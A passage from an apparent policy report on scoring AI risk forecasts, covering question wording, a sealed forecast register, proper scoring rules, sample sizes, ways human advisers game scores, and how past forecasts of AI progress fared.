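A pair of conditional forecasts is also easy to misread as an estimate of the law's effect. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, and half are calm while half have a frightening incident this spring. Parliament passes the law in 10 of the calm futures and 40 of the frightening ones. Without the law, the chance of a disaster next year is 10% in calm futures and 50% in frightening ones, and the law halves both. An accurate forecaster would then put the chance of a disaster at 21% if the law passes and 18% if it doesn't. The law looks slightly harmful, even though it halves the danger in every future, because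 parliament tends to pass it when the danger is already high.

The adviser can fix this by tying the condition to a choice that the minister is about to make with information the adviser already has, such as "if you sign the order on Friday". Then a spring scare can't explain both the decision and the disaster. The scoring body can still score only one forecast in each pair, but a good record on those forecasts gives some indirect reason to trust the others.

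### When nobody can settle the question

Careful wording doesn't guarantee a result. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for AI in 2025. One question, also posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether OpenAI would report a system "having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion" by 31 December (Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*). At the time, OpenAI graded its models on persuasion under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so the question had an event, a deadline and an official source.

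In April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the policy, to be handled through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The median forecaster in the survey had given the question 40%, while the Metaculus page shows 15%. The accuracy of these forecasts can't be compared because the organisers recorded the result as not applicable, according to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey.

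A stricter scorer could have answered "no", since a company that stops grading persuasion won't report a high grade. A forecast of 40% would then get a Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 15% would get 0.02. Both readings are defensible, so a scoring body that chooses between them after the event is also choosing whose forecast looks good. The question needed one more sentence, such as "if OpenAI stops publishing this score, the answer is no".

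AI risk advice is especially exposed to this because developers own many of the scales advisers would like to use and can change them at will. The same update cut OpenAI's risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", while other questions in the survey referred to a "medium" level. The scoring body should therefore keep a dated copy of any outside definition a forecast uses and settle the forecast by that copy.

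Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They built a system of AI agents that drafts questions from news articles and company forecasts, then rejects any that are trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle. Only about one draft in nine passed. A human expert carefully settled 100 of the questions that passed and annulled three, two because the named source turned out not to publish the figure and one because an American government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

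An AI system like this could draft forecasts from Rao's memos overnight, though a person should check how it later settles them. The automated settlers got four of the hundred questions wrong, two of them by giving an answer where the expert annulled the question. One of the models almost never annulled anything, because it tended to take search results at face value. The annulment rate for AI risk advice would probably be higher than 3%, because most of the system's questions were about subjects such as court cases and hurricanes, closed within three months, and relied on organisations that publish regularly.

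Long deadlines give sources more time to disappear. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, looked into forecasts from decades ago and found that even precise ones could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available figures differed, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over. Vague forecasts were impossible to check. Whether a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was true depends on what "reliable" means.

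Five rules would have prevented most of these failures:

1. Check that the named source already publishes the figure, and look at its latest edition before accepting the question.
2. Name a second source for use if the first one stops.
3. State the answer, or state that the question is void, if the category itself disappears.
4. Fix the day on which the scorer will read the source. Epoch AI had to raise one result in its analysis from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.
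5. Give the question to two people who didn't write it and ask each for an imaginary case that they would find hard to call. Rewrite it until they run out of cases.

### Advice already in vague prose

Most existing advice breaks all of these rules. An official who still wants to know how good it was can use the four-step method that Lehner and colleagues applied to ten intelligence products.

Someone lists each future event in the document, keeping the original wording even when it's vague. Several readers then study the document and write down the probability it conveys for each event, leaving aside their own beliefs, and the scorer averages their numbers. Other experts receive the list without the document or the probabilities and judge whether each event happened. Because they don't know the forecast, they can't skew their judgments for or against it. The scorer then compares the averaged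 probabilities with the outcomes.

The 2007 American estimate on Iraq, for instance, stated that outsiders were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five readers put the implied chance that outsiders would not be a major driver at 80%, 85%, 75%, 85% and 70%, an average of 79%. Of the two experts who judged the outcome, one was certain that the forecast had proved false. The other couldn't answer, but one firm answer was enough to settle the outcome if nobody disagreed. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.79², or 0.62, which is very poor, though Lehner and colleagues warn against judging a document by one forecast.

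Across the whole set, the experts could determine whether 144 events had happened. The probabilities readers inferred differed from how often the events happened by about 10 percentage points on average. For example, 7 of the 15 events that readers put at around 60% happened. That's a respectable result for documents written without scoring in mind, and it shows that vague advice can sometimes be checked.

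Lehner and colleagues later extended the work to 14 documents with 237 events, but they could settle only 187, which excluded about a fifth of the forecasts. When two experts both gave an answer, they agreed 79% of the time. If the experts are equally reliable and make their errors independently, each must be right about 88% of the time, because two such experts would both be right or both be wrong about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). Correcting for these errors changed the results only slightly. Of the events with inferred probabilities near 90%, 80% happened by the raw count and 84% after the correction.

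Hindsight may also have biased the readers, since most of them knew how things had turned out. But for three documents about 2011, they wrote down their probabilities near the start of that year, and the calibration was about the same. A more serious worry is that professional readers disagreed widely about the classified reports. The method also leaves out conditional forecasts, which make up much of what a minister asks for.

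The method works best on the day a memo arrives. If three of the minister's staff read Moreau's "we cannot exclude misuse by a lone actor" and write down 1%, 10% and 40%, they can ask her which she meant while she still remembers. If she refuses to say, the register can record the average of the three, with a note that it is the staff's interpretation of her words.

### The register

The 14 documents also show how a selective record can mislead. Their forecasts had large errors on average but were well calibrated. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to what the writers chose to include. A short document for busy readers leaves out the obvious, concentrates on difficult questions, and mostly describes what will probably happen. They compare the writers to a forecaster who judges 100 events but reveals only the ten she put near 75%. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, those ten will have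 an expected Brier score of about 0.19. Her score might have been far better if she had also revealed the other 90, many of them near-certain.

Step two is therefore a forecast register that holds every forecast an adviser gives, including those she gives by phone. The adviser should not make the entries herself, because she would be tempted to leave out rash forecasts or word them more favorably. The minister's staff would be tempted to leave out warnings the minister ignored. The best person for the job is a registrar who belongs to the scoring body and works for neither side.

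Haddad made his remark about research by summer in a phone call. The minister's secretary, who was on the line, sends the exact words to the registrar within an hour. The registrar drafts an event, a deadline and a source, and sends them to Haddad the same day. He can correct the draft and must choose the probability. The register keeps his original words beside the final version. If he won't give a number, the registrar records that he declined.

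The exact words matter because a paraphrase can change a forecast. Christiano said the takeover risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, which someone who thinks the risk is 5% could honestly say, but Constantin's headline has "about 10%". The subheading of Wells's article says that Christiano thinks AI will probably kill most of us. But Wells quotes him as saying that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

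Each entry needs a running number, the date, the adviser, the decision it was meant to inform, and the full forecast. Nobody edits or deletes an entry. If Rao changes his 65% to 40% in June, he makes a new entry that refers to the old one, so readers can see what he believed and when.

If each of the five advisers gives three forecasts a month, the register grows by 180 forecasts a year. The human expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on average to settle a question, and at that rate settling 180 would take 39 hours. AI questions will take longer, and so will the drafting, but one part-time official could probably do the work.

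The bigger drawback is that people may say less. Haddad is useful because he speaks freely, and he may stop if he has to approve a form for every guess. One compromise is to draw up a list of pending decisions beforehand, published or classified, and register only advice that bears on them. This would leave out some forecasts, but the choice of which to leave out wouldn't depend on how they turned out.

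### Sealing a forecast

If the register is kept in a government safe, outsiders have to trust that nobody rewrote it. A cryptographic commitment removes much of the need for that trust without revealing the advice. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the text, or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

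The registrar would seal Rao's forecast like this:

1. She writes the entry as a plain text file and adds a long string of random characters at the end.
2. She runs the file through SHA-256 and publishes the 64-character fingerprint that day, somewhere she can't later alter, such as a newspaper notice.
3. She keeps the file, with its random string, in the classified register.
4. After the deadline she gives the file to whoever has the right to see it. They compute the fingerprint themselves and compare it with the published one. If Rao's 65% had become 35% in the meantime, the two wouldn't match.

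Such fingerprints are already used to track companies' promises. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) stores a dated copy of OpenAI's safety page with its SHA-256 fingerprint. A scoring body could do the same for every outside definition its forecasts depend on.

The random string is essential because forecasts are short and easy to guess. Suppose a journalist knows the wording of Rao's question, and only the probability is secret. She can compute the fingerprint for each of the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the notice in the newspaper. Guessing the wording too would take longer, but a laptop can try millions of versions a second. Adding 64 random hexadecimal characters means there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, far more than any computer could try. The registrar needs a new random string for every entry, since opening one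 forecast reveals its string. She also has to keep the strings safe, because without the right one she can't prove what the fingerprint stood for.

A seal proves that the text existed by the day of publication and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that nothing is missing. Haddad could forecast the answers to five yes-or-no questions by sealing all 32 possible sets of answers. A year later, he could open the one that turned out to be entirely right, whose seal would pass every check, and never mention the others.

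Numbering the entries in sequence prevents this trick. The registrar includes the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one, linking them in a chain, and publishes the latest fingerprint every evening, even when there is nothing new. The fixed schedule also avoids revealing that advisers were unusually busy just before a model's release. When auditors later open the register, they can follow the chain from the first entry to the last. A missing or altered entry would break it, so they would find all 31 of Haddad's wrong sets of answers.

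The chain can't reveal phone calls that nobody entered. To find those, an auditor needs a list that the registrar didn't make, such as the minister's diary and phone log. Every few months, the auditor compares that list with the register. For each meeting or call with one of the five advisers, the register should hold either a forecast or a line stating that the adviser gave none. If Haddad rang the minister on the evening of 3 March and the register shows nothing, the auditor asks each of them separately what Haddad said.

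## Calculating scores that mean something

Once the scoring body has settled a forecast, calculating the score takes seconds. The hard parts are choosing a scoring rule that gives advisers no reason to misstate their beliefs and working out how much of the score is luck.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if an adviser can't expect a better score than the one she gets by stating the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if any other answer gives her a worse score on average. Take Rao, the analyst on the invented panel, and suppose he really puts the chance of a serious attack on a hospital at 65%. If he writes 65%, he expects a Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65², or 0.2275. If he writes 80% to get the minister's attention, or 50% to protect himself, he expects 0.25. For any belief p and stated probability q:

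expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Rao can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second term is the penalty for writing something he doesn't believe, and it is zero only if he is honest. The penalty is small for small departures, since shading a forecast by 10 points adds just 0.01.

Other rules that look fair don't have this property. If the score is the distance between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, Rao expects 0.455 if he writes 65% and 0.35 if he writes 100%, so he does better by claiming to be certain. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that the same is true for every belief above 50%. Counting how often an adviser was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because 51% and 99% earn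 the same score.

Kučinskas and colleagues also propose the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score that clients can read more easily. It is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage, so always saying 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. They first described it as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed out that for a single forecast it is just 1 minus the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The Index ranks people in the same order as the Brier score, so it is fine for a summary to the minister, but a bonus shouldn't depend on it.

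If Rao can revise his forecast at any time, averaging his Brier score over the days the question was open can reward him for overstating the risk. The question closes as soon as an attack happens, so an early forecast counts heavily if there is an early attack and hardly at all if there is none. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is not proper, and that a forecaster can gain by entering a much higher probability than she believes. Suppose an adviser expects a 10% chance of an attack every month, or 72% over a year. If the scorer averages over the months the question was open, she gets her best expected score by opening at 91%. The scoring body can fix this by always dividing the total by the full year and counting the months after an attack as zero error for everyone.

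### The logarithmic alternative

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the adviser gave to what happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better.

| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
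| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. They differ mostly at the ends of the scale, where the Brier score barely separates an adviser who said 1% from one who said 0.1%, though the first gave the event ten times the chance. This gives the logarithmic score an advantage when the danger is rare. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends even its infinite penalty for giving no chance to an event that happens, comparing it to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer bet.

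The same harshness makes the logarithmic score vulnerable to mistakes in recording outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example where true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the scorer sometimes swaps yes and no. If that happens in 2% of cases, a forecaster who knows every true probability does best by never going below about 4% or above 96%. One clerical error could undo years of good scores for an honest adviser who said 0.1%. The Brier score is the safer main measure for AI risk advice, where many outcomes are open to dispute. The logarithmic score is worth reporting alongside it, and the scoring body should refuse forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

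### Splitting the panel's score

Suppose the panel's first 40 forecasts have come due, and the registrar groups them by the probability the advisers gave.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The average Brier score is 0.19, and it splits into the same three parts that Mandel and Barnes calculated for the Canadian analysts. Of the 40 events, 19 (47.5%) happened.

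- Uncertainty, which they called variance, is 0.475 × 0.525 = 0.249.
- Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's actual rate and 47.5%. That is (0.375² + 0.075² + 0.125² + 0.325²) ÷ 4 = 0.067.
- Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its actual rate. That is (0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 4 = 0.0075.

So 0.19 = 0.249 − 0.067 + 0.0075, after rounding. The first number describes the questions, and the advisers can't change it. The second measures how much the advisers know. It is 27% of its largest possible value, slightly better than the best of Tetlock's experts and far below the Canadian analysts' 76%.

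The third number shows whether the minister can take the probabilities at face value, which she has to do whenever she weighs a risk against a cost. If backup systems cost a quarter of what an attack would, she should buy them when the chance of an attack is above 25%. An adviser whose "30%" events happen 15% of the time would lead her to buy when she shouldn't. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that such an adviser can still have a good Brier score by separating likely events from unlikely ones well enough.

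The panel looks overconfident because only 80% of the events it gave a 90% chance happened, but the minister has no reason yet to read its 90% as 80%. With ten forecasts in each group, a perfectly calibrated panel would have an average calibration error of 0.015 through luck alone, twice this panel's error.

With a long enough record, such a correction can help a lot. Mandel and Barnes replaced each Canadian probability f with f^2.2 ÷ (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2), which turns a cautious forecast of 75% into 92%. The typical gap between stated and actual rates fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit, because they picked the exponent that worked best on those same forecasts.

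Calibration is a poor target on its own, since an adviser can be perfectly calibrated just by always forecasting the overall rate. Paleka and colleagues show that knowing more can worsen calibration. In their example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is less well calibrated than a forecaster who gives every cardinal 1%, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

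### Baselines and hard questions

Scoring better than someone who answers 50% to every question is a low bar, and the 47.5% in the split can't be the baseline because nobody knew it beforehand. The registrar should write a baseline beside each forecast on the day she seals it. If attacks on the scale Rao describes disrupted a public hospital in six of the past ten years, the baseline for his 65% forecast is 60%. If one happens this year, he scores 0.1225 against the baseline's 0.16 and gains 0.0375. If none does, he scores 0.4225 against 0.36 and loses 0.0625. On average he gains only if his forecast is closer than the baseline to the true probability.

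Many scorers then divide the gain by the baseline's score to get a percentage called a skill score. MacKay warns that this can make a proper rule improper when the baseline isn't equal odds. He adds that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events that happen at different rates. Subtracting the baseline's score is enough, because nothing Rao writes can change that score.

Without an adjustment like this, an adviser's average score mostly reflects which questions they happened to get. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven AI models the same 40 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. On three sets of questions, the share due to the questions ranged from 61% to 87%. Five human advisers with different training would probably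 differ more than seven AI models do, but not enough to reverse that result.

Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages 0.125. One who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but cuts her score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is better. A minister who hired the panel to warn her about rare attacks would prefer the first forecaster, so the scoring body should report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

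When advisers answer different questions, scorers can estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the score. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, uses the market price's error as the difficulty of any question taken from a prediction market. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that in the institute's simulations, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a method from exam design to estimate people's skill and the questions' difficulty together.

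These adjustments have limits. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems answered a different set later, so the comparison is extrapolated. The company has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. Dominus found that forecasters tend to do best relative to the market on questions where the market is least certain, so the mix of questions can still bias a ranking. Many questions about AI risk also have no market price. The simplest solution for a panel of five is to have everyone answer some of the same questions, including some outside their own field.

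### How many forecasts a fair comparison needs

Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist answer the same questions, and Okafor's average Brier score would be 0.02 better in the long run. The gap between their scores on any single question depends heavily on the outcome, and a standard deviation of 0.2 for that gap is realistic. MacKay's formula implies that 0.2 is roughly the upper limit for two people whose probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points.

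Over n shared questions, the typical random error in the average gap is 0.2 ÷ √n. By convention, scorers call a gap real if it is at least 1.96 times that error, which would happen only 5% of the time if the two advisers were equally good. For an 80% chance of meeting that threshold, the true gap must be about 2.8 times the error (1.96 + 0.84). Detecting a true gap of 0.02 therefore requires √n to be 2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 28, so n is about 780 questions.

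| True gap in average Brier score | Shared questions needed | Time at 3 a month | Time at 15 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | About 31 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 0.05 | About 125 | 3½ years | 8 months |
| 0.02 | About 780 | 22 years | Over 4 years |

Each adviser now gives the minister three forecasts a month and the whole panel gives 15, so the last column requires every adviser to answer every question. At either rate, a very bad adviser could be identified within a year, but two good ones could both retire before anyone knew which was better. The real numbers would be higher because these assume the questions are independent, and ten forecasts about the same model launch provide less evidence than ten about unrelated events.

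MacKay won his mathematics department's prediction contest on the 2010 football World Cup, over 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. By his rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

Rankings are less reliable in large contests. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. When one forecaster's probabilities were typically off by 10 points and another's by 15, the better one won 78% of the time. With 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many slightly worse ones happened to err toward the actual outcomes. Aldous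 assumed that people's errors are independent, which is unrealistic because experts who read the same evidence tend to be wrong together. The superforecasters' second year suggests that a high rank isn't all luck, but a high rank is still weak evidence of any one person's skill.

Groups are much easier to judge than individual advisers. The panel's score of 0.19 is 0.06 better than always saying 50%, but over 40 forecasts with this spread of results, luck alone could easily produce that lead. About 140 forecasts would give an 80% chance of confirming it. The five advisers together make that many in a little over nine months, while one adviser alone would need almost four years. Methods can also be compared sooner, because many people's forecasts count towards each result. The IARPA tournament detected a difference between outcome and process accountability with at most 137 questions, but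 it averaged many volunteers' forecasts on each one.

A ministry could therefore learn in its first year or two whether its panel beats the baseline, whether discussion helps, and whether the label "high confidence" is reliable. Ranking the five advisers by name would take much longer, and a ranking published early would mostly reflect luck.

### How advisers can game a score, and how to stop them

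Every strictly proper scoring rule assumes that the adviser wants the best expected score on each question. She may instead want a good average, a high rank or a renewed contract, and each of these goals can give her a reason not to report what she believes.

The simplest way to game a score is to answer only easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p to protect that average, even if she knows the probability exactly. An adviser with an excellent average of 0.09 should therefore refuse anything between 10% and 90%. The signs are a growing number of refusals and many forecasts near 0% and 100%. The remedy is for the minister's office to choose the questions and for the scoring body to assign scores for any that are skipped. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*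 (2024) describes a competition that gave latecomers the median score of their group for the days they had missed. For a small panel, the baseline's score is a good substitute, perhaps with a small penalty for refusing without a reason.

An adviser can also stay close to the baseline to avoid being embarrassingly wrong. ForecastBench shows its AI forecasters the market price on many questions, and Dominus calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests. You can recognise an adviser like this because her forecasts are within a point or two of the baseline on nearly every question. Dominus proposes printing, beside every score, the score that copying the baseline would have earned. Sometimes an adviser stays close to the baseline honestly, because she knows nothing more than last year's rate. The minister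 should want to know that too, since she can look up last year's rate without an adviser.

Copying colleagues is harder to spot, and it helps an adviser whenever advisers are scored relative to one another. Suppose two advisers say 30% and 70%, and a third, who knows nothing, gives their average, 50%. Whatever happens, the first two average 0.29 and the third gets a better score, 0.25. A copier's forecasts arrive late and are close to the average of those already submitted. Relative scores also discourage advisers from sharing information, since a colleague who uses it moves up the ranking. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments. To address both problems, the scoring body can collect sealed forecasts before advisers talk, let them discuss the question, and then collect a second set. If it scores the first set by adviser and the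 second for the panel as a whole, sharing information helps everyone.

Forecasters make extreme predictions when only first place counts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. In a real 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, the winner said he had modelled what his rivals would submit as well as who would win the games.

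An adviser can also take this gamble across a whole set of forecasts. Haddad could answer twenty questions as if one developer were certain to pull far ahead in 2027. He would come top if he was right and last if he was wrong, while a colleague who weighed both possibilities would finish in the middle either way. Warning signs include forecasts that move towards 0% or 100% as a contract review approaches, and an adviser who ranks first one year and last the next.

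The best way to discourage advisers from gambling on their forecasts is to have no winner. MacKay notes that any bonus must rise in proportion to the score, because paying advisers for passing a threshold also encourages them to gamble. Dropping the lowest-ranked adviser each year has the same flaw, since an adviser in last place has little to lose from a wild guess. Keeping the running ranking secret until the forecasts are submitted also helps.

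If the ministry must choose one adviser, it can hold a weighted lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest rule without some randomness can make honesty the single best strategy for everyone. Their rule starts each of n advisers with an equal chance, then raises or lowers it according to how she did compared with the others:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the others' average score)

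Here the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. On a panel of five, an adviser who scores 0.85 when the others average 0.80 has a 21% chance of winning the prize lottery, barely better than the 20% she would have in a random draw. Her chance rises linearly with her own score, so she does best by forecasting honestly. A second version holds one such lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, which finds the best forecaster if there are enough independent questions.

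*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how many questions are enough to guarantee a good choice. With five advisers, this second version needs about 10,000 questions for a 90% chance of picking someone close to the best. Picking the adviser with the highest total would need fewer than 800 if everyone answered honestly. The paper also presents a rule that keeps forecasters nearly honest and needs a number of questions of the same order as the highest-total rule. A panel of five would need several years to answer enough questions under any of these rules, which is another reason not to pick a winner.

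An adviser who can't improve her forecasts may try to raise her score by disputing how the scoring body settled a question. Even neutral scorers differ about what counts as unanswerable, as Bosse and colleagues found when they checked their automated system. The signs of trouble are that an adviser appeals only when she has lost, or that her questions are voided far more often than other advisers' questions. The scoring body should set a deadline for appeals, give them to someone who doesn't know who made the forecast or what probability it carried, and calculate every score both ways while a dispute is open. A single dispute can matter a good deal, because if one of the panel's two failed "90%" forecasts turned out to have come true, the average score over all 40 would improve by 0.02. A gap of that size between two advisers takes 780 questions to detect.

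## Catastrophes, distant events and warnings that are heeded

Much of the most serious AI risk advice concerns events that have never happened, and advisers often give it in the hope of preventing them. An average over hundreds of forecasts is little help with such events. Forecasts about AI progress over a few years are much easier to score, and researchers have now scored a fair number.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

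From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they made forecasts alone, debated them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then debated again in mixed groups, revising as they went. Most spent dozens of hours on it.

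By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
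| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts may have expected faster technical change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

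Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend forecast.

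A forecast of "no change" would have been a very poor baseline for AI in 2025. The AI Digest's forecasting survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, included five benchmarks and two measures of AI's place in the wider world. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
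| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

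These forecasters predicted the benchmark results well, except on Cybench, but predicted revenue badly. The survey gave them an out-of-date revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of their error.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish much, but the largest error was on weapons, the most dangerous subject. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and some had expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report it.

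The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts' forecast was far too low, although a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and each was worth almost seven points.

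The panel's newest surveys look much further ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AI that outdoes top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it comes this century. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports that both the experts and the superforecasters put the chance of a major disaster caused by AI by 2050 above 50%, a forecast that can't be scored until after some of them have retired.

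### Accurate forecasters on both sides

An official would like to use forecasters' short-term records to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. The tournament's participants disagreed widely about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

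The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, and the small difference could easily have been luck.

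In the tournament, the forecasters who were accurate in the short run didn't lean towards either side, so a minister who gave their views extra weight would hardly change her overall estimate. This doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is worthless for judging long-run forecasts. Nobody can test that yet, because nobody knows whose estimate for 2100 is best.

Luck could also be hiding a connection. With 38 questions, much of the difference between any two people's scores is luck, and this pulls the scores' correlation with any other measure towards zero. More questions resolve in 2030 and should give a better test.

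Questions about AI alone may be more useful for this purpose than questions about hydrogen. On the four AI results in the table, the experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, the ratios come to about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The four results aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast run of progress would raise all four scores. Someone can also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

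### Ten quiet years

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an engineered epidemic at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. A minister with no reason to prefer either starts with even odds. A year without such an epidemic is 99% likely if the first adviser is right and 95% likely if the second is, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042.

| Quiet years in a row | Odds in favour of the 1% adviser | Minister's confidence in the 1% adviser |
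|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
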